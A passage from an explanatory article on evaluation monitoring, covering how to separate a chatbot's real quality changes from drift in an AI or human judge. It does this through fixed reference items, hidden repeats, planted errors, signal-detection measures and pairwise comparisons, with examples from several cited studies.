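| Product got worse | Product blamed in 41 of 60, judge in 2 | Product blamed in 56 of 60, judge in 2 |
| Judge became stricter, with or without a decline in the product | Judge blamed in 110 of 120 | Judge blamed in 120 of 120 |
| Judge became more lenient | Judge blamed in 60 of 60 | Judge blamed in 50 of 60 |

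The last row is a weaker test of the rule than it seems, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores. A more lenient judge gives higher scores, which could hardly have led Li to blame the product.

The rule works only if the fixed items come up often enough. A simulated harsher judge led the monitor to attribute the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers when there were 50 fixed items, one re-scored after every 20 answers, and an allowance of only 50 answers. This never happened with 200 fixed items and one re-scored after every five answers.

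When both alarms sound close together, the rule gives a verdict of "judge", which doesn't rule out that the product has got worse too. Li chose this because a changed judge makes the product's scores untrustworthy.

### When the judge is a person

Much of this also applies to human raters, since a saved answer stays the same whoever judges it. The fixed human scores aren't essential for detecting a change, because they are the same at both dates and cancel out when the test compares the average g with q. Their main use is to reduce noise. A company could therefore run the test on flaws that have no right answer, such as a condescending tone, by first recording how its raters judge the saved answers.

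Li's judge scores each item separately, so the product's answers can't influence its scores on the fixed items. Human raters' verdicts, however, may depend on what else they have been reading. If the product improves, its better answers could make raters stricter about the fixed items. The alarm would then correctly detect a change in the judge, but the product would have caused it.

So with human raters, we should often expect the judge and the system to change at once, and in that case Li's rule is designed to return "judge". A supervisor would still need the subtraction to find out what happened to the product.

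People also rate answers more slowly than models do. Li's test typically needed 370 chatbot answers to detect the stricter judge, which would take someone who reads 50 a day more than a week. Unlike a model that starts afresh with each item, people may remember the saved answers.

### Hidden repeats

The simplest reference items are ones the rater has already judged. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used them to study the phrase "rather than", which AI models overuse. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences from papers on language technology and marked each use of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing when the paper was written. They kept some sentences from 2019 in the second batch because the mix of items can shift how readily people apply a label.

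Each batch repeated 40 of its early sentences later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the repeated sentences the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", so the repeats showed no sign of a large shift within a batch.

The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and marked 11.5% of the uses from 2026 as annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set judged later. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The repeats can't show whether either annotator's standard changed between the two sets, because each repeat appeared in the same batch as its original. Testing that would have required repeating some of the early sentences in the later set.

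Forty repeats are also too few to reveal a moderate shift. If a rater reverses 20% of verdicts, that gives eight reversals, and all eight would have to go in the same direction for the shift to be statistically significant. With 200 repeats, the same rate gives 40 reversals, and a split of 27 to 13 would be enough.

Raters are less likely to remember their first verdict after a longer wait, but they may still contradict themselves a great deal. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the work twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's agreement with their own earlier work was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The study had a single reader and an unusual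 task. If raters of AI answers are similar, they might stop at the same phrase each time but change their minds about whether it is a flaw.

### Planted errors and tired raters

Repeated items can show that a rater's verdicts have changed, but not whether the rater has become stricter or started to read more closely. Planted errors can help, because the supervisor knows where they are. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and said how far they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of those that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones.

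By the formulas in the first section, those rates give a d′ of 1.1 and a c of +0.7, so the experts were inclined to accept what the AI had said. Dong and colleagues measured this only once, but a company could repeat the test to find out what had changed. Only the first row of the following table contains real data.

| Round | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | +0.7 |
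| Later, with a stricter standard | 60% | 19% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Later, reading more closely | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Later, when tired | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | +0.8 |

The second and third rows have the same catch rate, so the supervisor also needs the false alarms to tell them apart. The catch rate also depends on what the supervisor counts as a catch. The experts often disagreed with an altered score but didn't change their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score had been altered and 17% where it was right, so a supervisor would have learned little from their final scores about what they had noticed.

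Fatigue should lower d′, whereas a moved standard should leave it roughly unchanged. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for declining accuracy among 2,571 people who had each sorted 200 small pictures into ten kinds, such as cats and trucks. Eighteen of them were over 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session. Half of these had passed the attention checks, so the checks don't catch every lapse. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, which rules out harder pictures as the cause. A changed standard is also unlikely, because people have little room to become stricter about what counts as a truck. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply, while another had a brief lapse and recovered.

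Other declines are more ambiguous. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Tiredness could explain this, but so could a lower threshold for suspecting cancer. If the radiologists also found more cancers in the late morning, their threshold had probably dropped, whereas finding fewer would suggest tiredness.

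Planted errors are less useful for tracking a rater's threshold. They have to be clear enough for everyone to agree that they are errors, and a rater who becomes stricter was already failing most of those. Unchanged borderline answers track the threshold better, so a company needs both. When there is a right answer about whether a flaw is present, the company can also adjust its raters through balanced feedback or recalibrate their verdicts, as Epping and colleagues did with blood cells.

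### What comparisons leave out

A company can avoid much of the problem by showing raters an old and a new answer to the same question, unlabelled and in random order, because raters who have become stricter will be stricter about both.

But a new model that wins 70% of comparisons could be excellent or could still give dangerous advice every day, and whoever decides whether to release it needs to know which. Comparisons with a fixed old model also become less informative as the new model's lead grows. A lead of 800 Elo points already means an expected score of 99%, so further progress barely changes the score.

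Some faults also become apparent only with repetition. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that papers from 2026 used "rather than" about seven times as often as papers from 2019. Only about one use in ten annoyed either annotator, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that did. Yet the phrase was more common in the responses that raters had preferred in public training data. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that raters comparing single responses reward such a phrase where it looks careful and can't see how tiresome it becomes over a whole text.

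### How reference items wear out

Reference items work best when raters accept some and reject others. If saved answers come from a model so old that raters now reject nearly all of them, the acceptance rate has little room to fall. The shift in log-odds that took the reference items from 70% to 62% would take a set that starts at 5% only to 3.5%, and one that starts at 98% only to 97.2%. A supervisor can add newer answers before the old ones reach either extreme and have raters judge both sets for a while. Replacing the whole set at once would leave no overlap for comparing new ratings with the old standard.

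When raters remember a reference item and repeat their earlier verdict, their standard appears to have shifted less than it has, so the correction is too small. If acceptance of the reference items in the example had fallen by only 4 points for this reason, the corrected change would have been zero instead of +4. One solution is to randomly split a large set of saved answers and have raters judge one half in March and the other in September. No rater sees an answer twice, and the halves should be equally good on average, but the result is noisier.

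Saved answers can also become outdated. If a saved answer names a prime minister who has since left office, a rater who passed it in March and fails it in September hasn't become stricter. Judgments of tone or safety can also change for good reasons, for example because people have learned that a common piece of advice is harmful. Li acknowledges that if the meaning of quality changes, a growing gap between the judge and the fixed labels no longer shows that the judge is at fault, and suggests having people relabel the items periodically.

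New labels make the test current again, but they can't measure change since March. A company that wants both can keep the old verdicts too and report two figures. If the shift is the same in both sets, the chatbot in the example has an acceptance rate of 76% by September's standard and about 84% by March's.
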